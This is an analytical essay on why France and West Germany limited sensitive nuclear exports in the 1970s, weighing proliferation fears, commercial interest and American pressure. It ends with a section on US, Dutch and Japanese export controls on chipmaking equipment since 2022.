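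West Germany would have lost much more by cancelling the Brazilian agreement. Kraftwerk Union had a turnover of DM 1.48 billion (about $590 million) in 1975 and lost DM 47 million. The agreement was worth DM 12 billion, or about eight years of that turnover, although the company would have shared the work with some 300 other firms. It had DM 19.8 billion in orders, but many of the plants did not yet have construction licences. West Germany's nuclear exports totalled only about $70 million in 1974, so the industry depended heavily on orders it had not yet delivered.

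Renouncing future reprocessing sales cost much less. After the June 1977 announcement, West Germany sold Argentina a heavy-water reactor worth an estimated $1.6 billion, and it sold Spain another reactor in 1980. Argentina still wanted more than a reactor, and bought a heavy-water production plant from Switzerland. The two reactor orders suggest that West German firms could compete without offering reprocessing. But Gall had argued that West German and French firms used sensitive technology to win reactor orders, which suggests that giving it up would lose them customers, and two orders are too few to rule that out.

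### The collapse of reactor orders

GAO's figures for reactor exports show how quickly the market shrank.

| Period | Reactors from American firms | Reactors from other suppliers | Total capacity in megawatts | American share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1973 | 24 | 5 | 24,943 | 86% |
| 1974–1977 | 16 | 18 | 34,398 | 45% |
| 1978–1980 | 4 | 8 | 9,775 | 39% |

Export orders for reactors fell to a lower level in 1976. Customers ordered 16 reactors from abroad in 1974 and 10 in 1975, but only 3 in 1976. Orders averaged 4 a year from 1976 to 1980.

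Electricity demand was growing more slowly after the oil crisis, and reactors were becoming more expensive to build. Debt made it harder for developing countries to pay for them. The Iranian revolution and the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, both in 1979, made the slump worse, but neither they nor the American law of 1978 can have started it. American firms also lost the support of their home market. By 1981 they had received no recent reactor orders there, and utilities had cancelled six.

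West Germany and France together wanted between four and eight foreign orders a year, when all suppliers combined were getting about four. One semi-official West German estimate was that the country's industry needed four or five orders a year to survive, including two from abroad. Industry sources put the need at eight, including four exports. France hoped for two to four exports a year. By 1979 Måns Lönnroth and William Walker were warning, in a study that GAO cites, that a continued shortage of orders would severely strain several major manufacturers.

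Much of the trade suppliers gave up would therefore have failed anyway. Iran's new government intended to end its nuclear programme, so a West German reprocessing plant there would probably have lasted no longer than the reactors. Brazil did not build most of the reactors it planned, although West Germany kept its side of the agreement. The French plants for South Korea and Pakistan were more likely to have gone ahead, since both governments wanted them for reasons largely unrelated to electricity demand. These two contracts, each for a single plant, are the clearest cases of trade lost to non-proliferation policy.

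### The dispute over American losses

Most of the fall in American manufacturers' market share came before the 1978 law, which they blamed for damaging their exports. Their share of exported capacity fell from 86 per cent in 1970–1973 to 45 per cent in 1974–1977. If they had kept that 45 per cent after the law took effect, they would have sold about 4,400 megawatts in 1978–1980 instead of 3,780, a difference of less than one large reactor. With so few orders, a single contract could change the result, so the figures can rule out a large immediate effect but not a small one.

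The eight orders that American firms did not win in those years also give little support to the industry's case. Romania bought four reactors from Canada and Argentina bought one from West Germany, all of them heavy-water reactors, which American companies did not make. The Commerce Department said Argentina had chosen this type partly because it was uncertain about American fuel supplies, but Argentina had plenty of natural uranium and already had two similar orders with West Germany. State Department officials said the law played no part in Spain's order from West Germany. South Korea, which wanted more than one supplier, bought two reactors from France, and both the officials and Westinghouse thought American policy had contributed somewhat to that decision. If the heavy-water orders are left out, American firms won four of the seven remaining orders.

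American companies had probably lost more sales to US policy before the law than to the law itself. Iran ordered six reactors from West Germany and France between 1975 and 1977, while American companies could not get firm commitments because Iran rejected Washington's demand for a veto over reprocessing the spent fuel. But the Iranian revolution would have threatened American reactors as much as European ones. In Brazil, American limits on enrichment exports and doubts about American fuel supplies helped West Germany win the sale. GAO found that US policy was not decisive in Spain, where West Germany offered better financing, or in South Africa, where General Electric withdrew after its consortium with a European firm broke up.

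The best-documented claim of a sale lost under the law itself concerned parts for Argentina's new reactor. Combustion Engineering, an American manufacturer, was apparently a leading contender to supply the reactor vessel and other components. Argentina had not accepted full-scope safeguards, and a West German firm won the contract while the American and Argentine governments were discussing a solution. American industry officials valued the contract at $60 million and 200 jobs for three years, or 600 person-years of work. A single large power plant provided 39,000 person-years, according to a West German study. Westinghouse's sale of two reactors to South Korea in 1979 involved about $1.4 billion of American exports.

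GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) found "little evidence" that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 had caused lost sales. The Commerce Department fairly objected that proven lost sales were the wrong test. Customers choosing a reactor weigh price, financing, fuel supply and politics together, so even when American export rules made an offer less attractive, it may be impossible to identify one decisive reason for the choice. In its 1981 review, GAO accepted that American companies were at "some disadvantage" but still could not quantify it.

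The disadvantage came partly from uncertainty about American supply. *Public Law 95-242* (U.S. Congress, 1978) was meant partly to ensure that the United States would be a reliable supplier to countries with effective non-proliferation policies. Almost two years later, European officials told the Americans that they had less confidence in the United States as a supplier than before. Most export licences were for minor items and came on time, but the vast majority of those for major exports came late. South Korea insisted on the right to cancel its Westinghouse contracts if licences were delayed. Taiwan, which had bought all six of its reactors from American firms, asked for international bids in 1980 and wanted each bidder's government to commit to licences and forty years of fuel services.

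The loss of fuel business also weakened American influence. Some customers cited the law when they ended enrichment contracts, although Europeans had begun to look for other suppliers years earlier. GAO's *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy* (November 1980) called reliance on American enrichment as a non-proliferation tool "an outdated idea". An earlier GAO review had expected American sales to support non-proliferation policy in an expanding market, but warned that a growing number of suppliers would make joint controls essential. The number of suppliers did grow, but the market did not expand as the review had expected.

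### How much delay the restraint bought

In a 1981 review, GAO found that the law had shown little effect so far on the spread of nuclear weapons. Since 1978 no further country had acknowledged exploding a nuclear device, twelve more had ratified the NPT, and demand for enrichment and reprocessing plants had eased somewhat. But Pakistan seemed to be seeking a bomb, and other suppliers had sold sensitive technology over American objections. GAO could not tell how far American policy had influenced these events. Falling reactor orders alone would have reduced demand for enrichment and reprocessing plants, because a country with fewer reactors has less fuel to enrich or reprocess.

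American intelligence had thought that a reprocessing plant could allow Pakistan to build a plutonium device as early as 1978. Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, dates Pakistan's first highly enriched uranium to 1983 and its plutonium production to 1998. The gap between 1978 and 1983 suggests that losing the plant delayed Pakistan by roughly five years. That is probably an upper estimate, because 1978 was a worst case that depended on a working plant, and France might not have finished it in time. The loss seems to have delayed the plutonium route by much longer, but Pakistan did not need that route once it could enrich uranium.

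Broader studies compare many countries to separate the causes. Koch used event history analysis, which follows each country year by year and estimates what raises or lowers its chance of making a particular decision. Her data cover every country from 1939 onward. She found that facing a strategic rival in the nuclear field and having previous experience with reactors had the greatest effect on the decision to start a nuclear weapons programme.

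The second result suggests that the 1970s policy of restricting enrichment and reprocessing plants while encouraging reactor sales did not make the remaining trade harmless. It does not prove that selling reactors causes weapons programmes, since a government already interested in weapons may buy a reactor partly for that reason.

Koch also found that governments were more likely to speed up existing programmes when their nuclear agencies were more independent, and less likely when civilian control over the military was weaker. These findings concern politics inside the buying country, so they do not show how many years a supplier can delay a programme by refusing to sell a plant.

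Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, studied attempts to persuade countries to give up weapons programmes. She combined 14 datasets into more than 8,000 observations, each covering one country in one year between 1945 and 2012. The most common coercive tactics were more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it, and success depended most on how the tactic affected the target's sense of security. She therefore recommended reducing the demand for weapons rather than the ability to make them.

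South Korea fits this finding only partly. American pressure stopped the French plant, but South Korea resumed missile work when it again feared losing American protection. Petrovics's results cover several kinds of pressure and reward, so they cannot show whether refusing an export works better than, for example, threatening sanctions.

Research on proliferation has often focused on the buyers of nuclear technology. In a book roundtable published by ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, two reviewers, Sarkar and MacDonald, criticised the political scientist Nicholas Miller for paying too little attention to supplier countries.

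Researchers also disagree about how much foreign help a weapons programme needs. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports R. Scott Kemp's argument that governments rely too much on restricting technology because they wrongly believe that most countries need imports to build a bomb. At an event held by Carnegie (2010), an American research institution, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig and the proliferation analyst David Albright discussed how countries rarely develop weapons programmes entirely on their own, and instead get help from other governments, firms or illicit networks.

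If Kemp is right, refusing to sell a plant can delay a bomb but seldom prevents one. Refusal can do more if outside help is usually necessary, provided that it covers all the important sources. Pakistan's case partly supports both views, since it needed foreign designs and parts for its centrifuges but did not need a government to sell it an enrichment plant.

### Whether denial leads to secret programmes

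French officials objected that refusing to sell technology might push countries to develop their own. They also thought that a government wanting a bomb would use a special facility, not a commercial plant under inspection. On this view, a supplier that refused to sell a commercial plant would lose business and influence without removing the real danger.

A secret programme counts against a refusal only if the refusal caused it and it brought the country closer to a bomb than the denied plant would have. Brazil is the best evidence that a refusal can cause a secret programme, although its rulers had wanted to keep the option of building a nuclear explosive before any supplier refused them. Brazil's secret programme never produced a weapon, so the refusal to supply centrifuges may have driven the work into secrecy but still slowed it.

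Pakistan is weaker evidence that refusing exports causes secret programmes. According to Koch, Pakistan decided to start a weapons programme in 1972, before the French contract, and first decided to speed it up in 1975, before the United States began pressing it to give up the French plant. Pakistan decided to speed up again in 1977, when the contract was in doubt, so the prospect of losing the plant may have added some urgency.

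The French argument about special facilities also did not address the Carter administration's objection in the Brazilian case, which was that engineers could use what they learned in a commercial plant to build a secret one.

A supplier can more easily defend refusing a sale when the buyer can get the civilian nuclear service it needs in another way. GAO argued that the new European enrichment companies reduced American control over fuel, but that a country able to buy from several suppliers would find it harder to justify its own enrichment plant.

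The United States did less to provide an alternative to reprocessing. It had offered to store limited quantities of foreign spent fuel but had not followed through after three years. GAO recommended that it either carry out the offer or withdraw it. Meanwhile, a worldwide surplus of enrichment capacity had eased customers' worries about fuel supply.

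## Why suppliers accepted the losses

West Germany renounced reprocessing sales six months after France did, probably for different reasons. The competing explanations for the two decisions are fear of new nuclear states, commercial calculation and pressure from allies. France had nuclear weapons, a domestic reprocessing business and a president who worried about proliferation. West Germany had no nuclear weapons and no comparable business, and it needed exports more. It acted largely to ease a quarrel with its allies, and it kept its contract with Brazil.

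### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When suppliers should act | What they should give up | Who should act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of new nuclear states | After signs that a buyer wants a bomb | Plants that yield bomb material, whatever they are worth | States with nuclear weapons and forces abroad |
| Commercial calculation | When a sale is worth little, or another business can replace it | Cheap items with few reactor orders attached | Suppliers with services to sell instead |
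| Pressure from allies | After American demands, threats or rewards | Whatever Washington objects to most | Suppliers that depend most on the United States |

The kind of plant that suppliers gave up is weak evidence of their motives. A small reprocessing plant was among the most dangerous things they sold and also one of the cheapest, so they had reason to drop it first whether they cared more about proliferation or revenue. Cases such as the Brazilian agreement are more useful because the danger was a reason to give up the sale and the price was a reason to keep it.

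The order in which governments acted suggests that dependence on Washington did not determine when they gave up sales. The United States already refused to export sensitive technology, and Canada tightened its terms soon after India's nuclear test. France renounced reprocessing sales in December 1976, before West Germany did in June 1977, although France was less dependent on Washington. It had left NATO's military command in 1966 and had its own nuclear deterrent.

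### Fear of new nuclear states

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that a state able to fight a ground war on another country's territory has a great deal to lose if that country acquires nuclear weapons, whether it is the country's rival or its protector. It can no longer threaten or intervene as easily, and a regional arms race may draw it into a conflict. A state without that reach has much less to lose, and may even gain if the new weapons constrain an enemy.

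In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) tested this reasoning on a new dataset of sensitive nuclear transfers. He found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most and that the data did not support economic explanations. In remarks that appeared in the Cato Institute's *Exporting the Bomb*, he added that a powerful state has less influence over allies with their own arsenals because they depend less on its protection.

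In a later article, Kroenig compares this theory with a simpler one, under which states oppose their enemies getting nuclear weapons but worry less about their friends getting them. The 1970s cases are evidence against the simpler theory, because the United States tried to stop plants in South Korea, Pakistan and Brazil, which all had friendly governments.

Kroenig's theory also fits the contrast between the United States and West Germany. American troops were in South Korea, so a South Korean bomb could have drawn the United States into a nuclear war or made American protection less important. West Germany had no forces to send to South America and would have lost little military freedom if Brazil had built a bomb. Hilfrich concludes that Schmidt's government was content to leave the military side of the Brazilian deal to "the superpower patron".

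The theory explains France less well. French military reach in South Asia was limited throughout the decade and did not grow between 1974, when Saint-Gobain signed the Pakistani contract, and 1976, when Giscard changed policy. The company signed five months after India's test, so the test did not produce immediate restraint either. French leaders received more evidence about Pakistan's aims in the following years, but the same evidence was available to Chirac, who defended the sale.

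Another part of Kroenig's argument fits France and West Germany poorly. According to Good Authority's *Why do states share nuclear secrets*, he finds that states relying on a superpower for their security are less likely to export sensitive technology. West Germany relied on American protection more than France did, yet it made the largest such sale of the decade and refused to cancel it. A few exceptions don't disprove a statistical tendency, and economic motives could have been decisive for West Germany even if they were not in most other cases.

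Canada is a better example of a supplier reacting to India's test. *Inter-Continental Rebellion* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, compares Canada with France and West Germany between 1968 and 1978. It finds that Canada's view of what it could properly export shifted decisively towards restraint after 1974. Kroenig's theory would not predict this, because Canada had little military reach. The plutonium for the Indian device came from a reactor Canada had supplied, which probably mattered more than any general fear of proliferation.

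### Selling a service instead of a plant

A supplier that refuses to sell a reprocessing plant can offer to reprocess the customer's fuel in its own country. The customer then pays for the work year after year, and the supplier keeps its technology.

Refusing to sell a plant can be more profitable than selling it if the customer buys fuel services instead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a supplier can earn a profit of 20 by building a plant abroad, or 3 a year for fifteen years by reprocessing the customer's fuel. At a discount rate of 8 per cent a year, the service is worth about 25.7 today, so refusing the plant is more profitable if the customer is at least 78 per cent likely to buy the service. A customer with many reactors and no other seller might well buy it, but one that wants plutonium under its own control will not.

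France was expanding its reprocessing plant at La Hague and, as its officials recognised, could expect to gain from a general rule against selling such plants. West Germany had no plant on that scale, so giving up its own sales brought it no similar business and, if anything, removed a competitor to the French reprocessing service.

The gain from selling reprocessing services does not explain why France cancelled the Pakistani contract. Pakistan had one small power reactor, which would have provided little work for La Hague even if Pakistan had agreed to send the fuel. By cancelling, France exposed itself to a claim for compensation and risked other business with Pakistan. French leaders had good reason to say that they put trade second in this decision. That claim is less convincing for the general renunciation of December 1976, which did not affect the Pakistani contract and suited the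 French reprocessing industry.

France also did not put non-proliferation first everywhere. It sold Iraq the Osirak reactor when it badly wanted Middle Eastern oil and export orders. *Oil for Atoms* (2022), a history of nuclear trade in the Persian Gulf, finds that the energy crisis intensified competition among Western countries for the producing states' oil and dollars. It also argues that the growing American partnership with Saudi Arabia emboldened France to export nuclear technology to the region. Iraq had joined the NPT, so French officials could argue that the risk was lower there than in Pakistan. But France also had much more to gain from good relations with Iraq, an oil producer, than with Pakistan.

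Commercial motives do not easily explain when suppliers renounced these sales. Foreign reactor orders had collapsed by 1976. Competition for the few that remained should have led suppliers to offer more of their sensitive technology, but France and West Germany promised to offer less. The slump may have persuaded them that reprocessing plants no longer attracted many reactor orders, but no French or German document cited by the historians of these cases gives that as a reason.

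Commercial interests explain the limits of West German restraint. According to Sarkar, the country's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 7.5 per cent in 1965–1969 to 20 per cent in 1975–1979. Its June 1977 promise did not cover enrichment, and it still wanted to develop the jet nozzle enrichment process commercially.

### Competition among suppliers

Eliza Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), looks at the market as a whole. When several countries can supply the same technology, a buyer can set them against one another and demand a lower price, a more capable plant or weaker controls. A buyer with ten possible suppliers could choose 210 different groups of four to bid against each other. Even when a buyer negotiates with only one supplier, that supplier knows the others are available.

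In Gheorghe's theory, only the great powers can stop this competition, by getting suppliers to follow common rules. This is easiest when there is only one great power. Two can also do it if their rivalry is mild, but intense rivalry gives them reasons to undermine each other. She therefore expects that nuclear weapons spread faster before the mid-1970s, when Soviet-American rivalry was most intense, than afterwards.

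To test this, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. By her count, seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, or roughly one every four years, and two did between 1975 and 1990, or roughly one every eight. Only North Korea acquired them between 1991 and 2014, while South Africa gave its weapons up.

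The pattern fits her theory, but ten countries are too few to separate competition among suppliers from other causes, such as the NPT. The early total also includes the United States and Britain, which she does not list among the countries whose programmes the market helped.

Gheorghe also credits the suppliers' group with stricter rules than it had. She writes that from 1976 the superpowers demanded that members stop selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none. But the guidelines asked only for "restraint", which they didn't define, and France had secured an exemption for existing contracts. In her later book, *Market of Doom*, she places Brazil among the latecomers that faced coordinated discipline from suppliers. Brazil did face such discipline when it asked for centrifuges, because Britain and the Netherlands could veto the sale. But it still signed a contract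 that included a reprocessing plant and another enrichment method.

Gheorghe's theory can explain why restraint became easier for both France and West Germany after 1974. Its main weakness is that it cannot explain why France cancelled a signed contract and West Germany did not, since both countries faced the same two superpowers in the same market at the same time.

A supplier that gave up export sales lost less business if its rivals promised to do the same. This helps explain why France, having renounced such sales, urged West Germany to follow.

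### Pressure and rewards from Washington

Alliances shaped nuclear trade long before the United States tried to restrict it. Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries used them to strengthen allies and to support the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies also used them to build ties with other democracies. He found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided their choice of partners.

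Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller trace the trade in civil nuclear technology to rivalry between the groups of countries led by the United States and the Soviet Union. Each superpower shared the technology to keep its followers and attract others. The argument implies that the superpowers could restrict the trade more easily once their rivalry eased. It also implies that a superpower must be careful about punishing its own followers, because it needs them. That was why Washington hesitated to withhold reactor fuel to pressure West Germany.

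Peter Tzeng used hundreds of declassified documents to study how the United States intervened in the sales to Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan. He found that American officials had concrete means of pressure in every case. Their nuclear leverage came from technology, financing and fuel, and Tzeng argues that the United States has since lost much of it.

His argument applies best to the buyers. South Korea wanted American credits for its second reactor, so the threat to withhold them was serious. Pakistan had less to lose in nuclear trade, so Washington relied more on aid and arms for leverage. The United States had some influence over Brazil because it supplied fuel, but West Germany had promised Brazil an enrichment plant, which would have ended that influence.

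The United States had fewer ways to press the suppliers. The Symington amendment of 1976 threatened to cut off American economic and military aid to countries that exported or imported enrichment and reprocessing technology without full-scope safeguards. This was a real penalty for Pakistan, but France and West Germany did not depend on American aid. A paper in the Ford Library, written during the preparation of Ford's nuclear policy statement, describes Washington as "ineffective" in trying to persuade the two governments to drop their sales. It also puts the American share of the world export market at 70 per cent, although American firms were by then winning fewer than half of new reactor orders. Cleary (2012) reviews these cases and Iran's in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* and concludes that American policy was hardly steadfast.

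Ludlow (2020), in *Article Review 942*, a review of Sarkar's work, points out that earlier quarrels had given the United States something to offer France. France had built nuclear weapons against American wishes, and the United States had restricted technical help in response. It could now relax those restrictions as a reward. West Germany had accepted the main American demand in the 1960s. It had renounced the bomb and joined the NPT, so it had no weapons programme for the Americans to help, and the United States had little left to offer it in the 1970s.

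The United States probably did not help the French nuclear program in exchange for France's decision on Pakistan. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* shows that the help began under Nixon, years before the dispute over the plant. Washington asked for nothing directly in return at first, and Kissinger later said that the "real quid pro quo" was the general direction of French policy.

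France also took some steps that Washington had not forced on it. *Page 36 from FCO 66751* (2023), the description of a British file, records that French officials told the Americans about safeguards they planned to adopt voluntarily. Buyers would have to put any future reprocessing plant under safeguards, even one they built without outside help. The Americans were relieved, but decided not to tell other governments for fear of offending the French. France would have had little reason to volunteer these safeguards if it had been acting only under American pressure.

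The evidence for outside pressure is stronger for West Germany. In a December 1976 telegram that Sarkar quotes, the American ambassador reported a conversation with Hans Lautenschlager, a senior Foreign Office official. Lautenschlager insisted that Bonn could not change the Brazilian agreement, but said that "something had to be done" about Carter's concerns. Six months later Bonn renounced future reprocessing sales. The promise met some of the American and French objections without changing the Brazilian agreement, which is roughly what Lautenschlager's remark suggested.

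### "If we do not sell, someone else will"

Almost every government in this trade argued at some point that if it refused a sale, a rival would make it instead. If that is true, the supplier loses the business and the buyer still gets the technology, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

In the 1950s, according to Gheorghe, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to be India's supplier because each feared that the other would do too little to keep India from a bomb. British officials had worried in 1951 about "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". Indian officials encouraged the competition. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy commission, accepted an invitation to Moscow in 1955 while the Americans were arranging a reactor sale, and India then kept American officials unsure about what the Soviets had offered. The competition gave India better equipment on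 easier terms, including the heavy water for the Cirus reactor.

According to an Indian diplomatic letter of November 1974 that Sarkar quotes, State Department officials argued again after India's test that the United States should lead in supplying reactors. Otherwise, they said, "some other country would provide the reactors", possibly with weaker safeguards. A National Security Council study the next month also noted that customers could turn to less careful suppliers, but it concluded that the suppliers should hold a conference and agree on common rules.

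West German officials applied the argument to the Americans themselves. Foreign Minister Genscher repeated Hermes's suspicion of American firms to his Brazilian counterpart when they met to sign the agreement. Even after Schmidt accepted that Carter had idealistic motives, he told the Italian prime minister that American industry, politicians and unions also had "tangible motives of competition".

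Rivals sometimes did take the lost sales. Hilfrich notes that Brazil first approached Westinghouse and turned to West Germany after the American government barred the company from supplying the whole fuel cycle. The United States also stopped a West Berlin company from supplying equipment for India's heavy-water plants, partly by threatening to use the powers that the wartime Allies still held in the city. East German and Czechoslovak suppliers then took over the business. Ludlow calls this an East-West defeat, and the case suggests that the two blocs cooperated less consistently than Gheorghe's theory assumes.

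The argument was much weaker for complete enrichment and reprocessing plants. The United States, France and West Germany's Urenco partners had refused Brazil the enrichment technology it wanted, and no government is known to have supplied Pakistan with a complete replacement for the French plant.

The number of possible suppliers explains much of the difference. Suppose each supplier independently refuses a request nine times out of ten. A buyer with ten possible suppliers still has about a 65 per cent chance of finding one that agrees (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With only two, the chance is 19 per cent. Many firms could make pumps, inverters and other parts, but very few countries could deliver a working reprocessing plant.

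Suppliers watched one another, so one country's refusal to sell affected the others' decisions. Until France renounced exports of reprocessing plants in December 1976, West German officials could point to French sales to justify their own. West Germany followed in June 1977, and after that neither government could use the other as an excuse. The argument that rivals would sell anyway had been partly self-fulfilling, because suppliers who believed it had a reason to sell, and their sales gave rivals evidence that it was true.

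The argument also depends on the rival's product being as good and arriving as soon, which was not the case for Brazil's enrichment plant or Pakistan's reprocessing plant.

### Domestic politics and prestige

French institutions made it easier for Giscard to change policy than it was for a West German chancellor. The state largely controlled the French nuclear industry, and once Giscard had set up a council on foreign nuclear policy, which he chaired, he could use it to overrule the CEA. The council also set out to bring French exports into line with the London guidelines.

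According to Sarkar, two West German ministries favoured nuclear exports: the economics ministry, which licensed them, and the research ministry, which dealt with the industry and represented the country at the IAEA. Executives from the reactor builder, banks, utilities and government met on one another's supervisory boards. Foreign Office officials who opposed the Brazilian deal had to persuade all these groups without Schmidt's support.

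Party politics also gave Giscard a reason to restrict exports that Schmidt lacked. Giscard had only narrowly beaten the Socialist François Mitterrand in 1974, and he soon fell out with the Gaullists who had supported him. Sarkar argues that this opposition at home gave him a reason to improve relations with Washington. In Martinique in December 1974, he assured President Ford that France shared the American concern about proliferation.

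The recession made foreign orders more valuable to both governments. Ludlow argues that large contracts for advanced technology offered jobs, foreign currency and national prestige when much of the economy was struggling. He compares the dispute with one in the early 1980s, when American pressure again failed to make Western European governments abandon a Siberian gas pipeline that promised similar contracts.

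Public pressure seems to have hardened the West German position. Hilfrich argues that both sides staked their national credibility on the Brazilian agreement, which made compromise difficult. German newspapers were already warning in December 1976 that cancelling the agreement would do great damage. Schmidt released the reprocessing blueprints after what he took as an ultimatum from Carter, and he renounced future sales only after Carter had softened his tone.

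The sequence suggests that Schmidt could concede more once he no longer appeared to be obeying an ultimatum, but it is not proof, because a promise about future sales was always easier for him to make than a change to the Brazilian contract. In France, too, Kissinger's widely reported visit in August 1976 provoked Chirac to defend French sovereignty in public, but France later cancelled its sale almost in secret. In both countries, leaders gave up more when they could present the decision as their own.

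### Which explanation fits best

France probably cancelled the contract mainly because it feared proliferation. Neither the gain from services nor the known American rewards can explain a decision that exposed France to a claim for compensation, whereas Giscard had been concerned about proliferation since early in his presidency. But he did not act on that concern until Chirac had left and he had taken authority over exports away from the CEA. France could afford to cancel because the plant was worth little compared with reactor sales. It might well have behaved differently if the contract had been worth as much as West Germany's agreement with Brazil.

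Pressure from allies best explains West Germany's renunciation of June 1977. Some Foreign Office officials feared proliferation, but they had lost the argument in 1975. Commercial interest then limited the concession. Bonn gave up further sales of a type it had made only once, but kept the contract its industry was counting on.

Fear and alliance pressure stopped small sales and changed promises about future ones, but they did not stop West Germany's agreement with Brazil. This is evidence against any explanation that leaves out commercial interests, including Kroenig's statistical result if applied to West Germany alone.

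The French part of this judgement could change if more records became available. Much of the evidence for Giscard's motives comes from what French officials told Americans, and those officials had reason to sound cooperative. Sarkar used French foreign ministry files but does not list CEA records among her sources. A 2008 French law permanently closes public records that could help someone make nuclear weapons, and these may include papers on what the company delivered to Pakistan.

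Records of the council's meetings in the autumn of 1976 would be especially useful. They might show whether ministers compared the loss of plant sales with the expected earnings from La Hague, and whether Giscard had decided to end the Pakistani contract before Washington offered him anything for it. They might also show what the CEA's leaders told Giscard about Pakistan's intentions, and how much he believed.

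## Allied controls on chipmaking equipment since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the machines that make advanced computer chips and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Both adopted controls in 2023. As with reprocessing plants in the 1970s, only a few countries can supply the best machines, and the United States is asking allies to give up important business. The toolmakers lost little at first, because Chinese factories stocked up early and could still buy older models. But by December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that would extend much wider controls to allied companies if their governments did not act.

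### How a few machines limit the supply of AI chips

A chip factory builds circuits on a thin silicon disc, called a wafer, one layer at a time. Deposition machines coat the wafer with a film. Lithography machines project a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and etching machines then remove the film wherever the pattern leaves it exposed. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times, checking for defects along the way. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography. Tokyo Electron of Japan and the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research are leaders in deposition and etching, and KLA, also American, specialises in inspection.

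Lithography largely determines how small the circuits can be. In a dense pattern, the narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is about k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The best of them, immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and with an NA of 0.33 their limit is about 10 nanometres.

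A factory without EUV machines can still make finer circuits by splitting one pattern across several DUV exposures, with extra deposition and etching each time. Chinese factories make Huawei's Ascend AI chips this way, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a Dutch technology news report. The extra steps cause more defects. The Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites industry estimates that only about 40 per cent of the chips on such a wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. A factory therefore needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips, and each wafer takes more machine time. A country that can neither import nor build better machines can make only a limited number of AI chips, however much it spends on factories.

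ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. It depends on specialised suppliers, including the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf. A newcomer would have to reproduce that supply chain as well as the machine, and would lack ASML's experience of keeping machines running in customers' factories.

### American rules and allied licences

The first restriction came in 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, says the machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale itself. American officials instead showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy.

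In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) said that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles and to monitor its population. Because Chinese policy combines civilian and military industry, exporters often could not tell what a machine would be used for. The rule therefore required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even if they did not know its purpose and even if the equipment was foreign. Officials would refuse most applications, but would decide case by case on equipment for factories in China owned by American or allied companies.

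The rule did not stop foreign companies from selling foreign-made machines, so a Chinese factory that could no longer buy from Applied Materials might still buy from Tokyo Electron. Reuters' *Dutch respond to US-China policy with own plan to curb semiconductor tech* reported that American officials held months of talks with the Dutch and Japanese governments. Japan issued its rules in May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. They cover 23 types of equipment, including eleven for deposition, four for lithography and three for etching, according to the International Energy Agency's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024).

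On 8 March 2023, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament about her plans to control exports of chipmaking equipment, and from 1 September exporters needed a licence for the most advanced immersion machines. She said in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) that early notice would help companies adapt. The notice also gave Chinese customers almost six months to buy these machines before the licence requirement took effect.

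Washington tightened its own rules again in October 2023, adding more equipment and extending the controls to Macau and to countries under American arms embargoes. In September 2024, the Dutch extended their licensing to more DUV machines. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) gives security as the reason. According to amuse on X, ASML told shareholders that two of its immersion models would now need Dutch licences instead of American ones. Washington had required its own licences for these machines until the Netherlands adopted a similar rule.

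The United States can require a licence for a machine built abroad partly because of the foreign direct product rule. Faegre Drinker (2024), a law firm, explains that a foreign-made item falls under American export law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant that is itself such a product. For example, a company outside the United States might use American design software to build an etching machine for sale to a Chinese factory. If the rule covers that type of machine and that customer, the company needs an American licence, even though the machine never enters the United States.

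The United States applied this kind of rule to chips and supercomputers in October 2022 and extended it to chipmaking machines in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also covers machines containing parts, such as chips, that nobody could make without American technology, and almost any modern machine contains chips. On the same day as this extension, the government added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its list of foreign customers that exporters need a licence to supply, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

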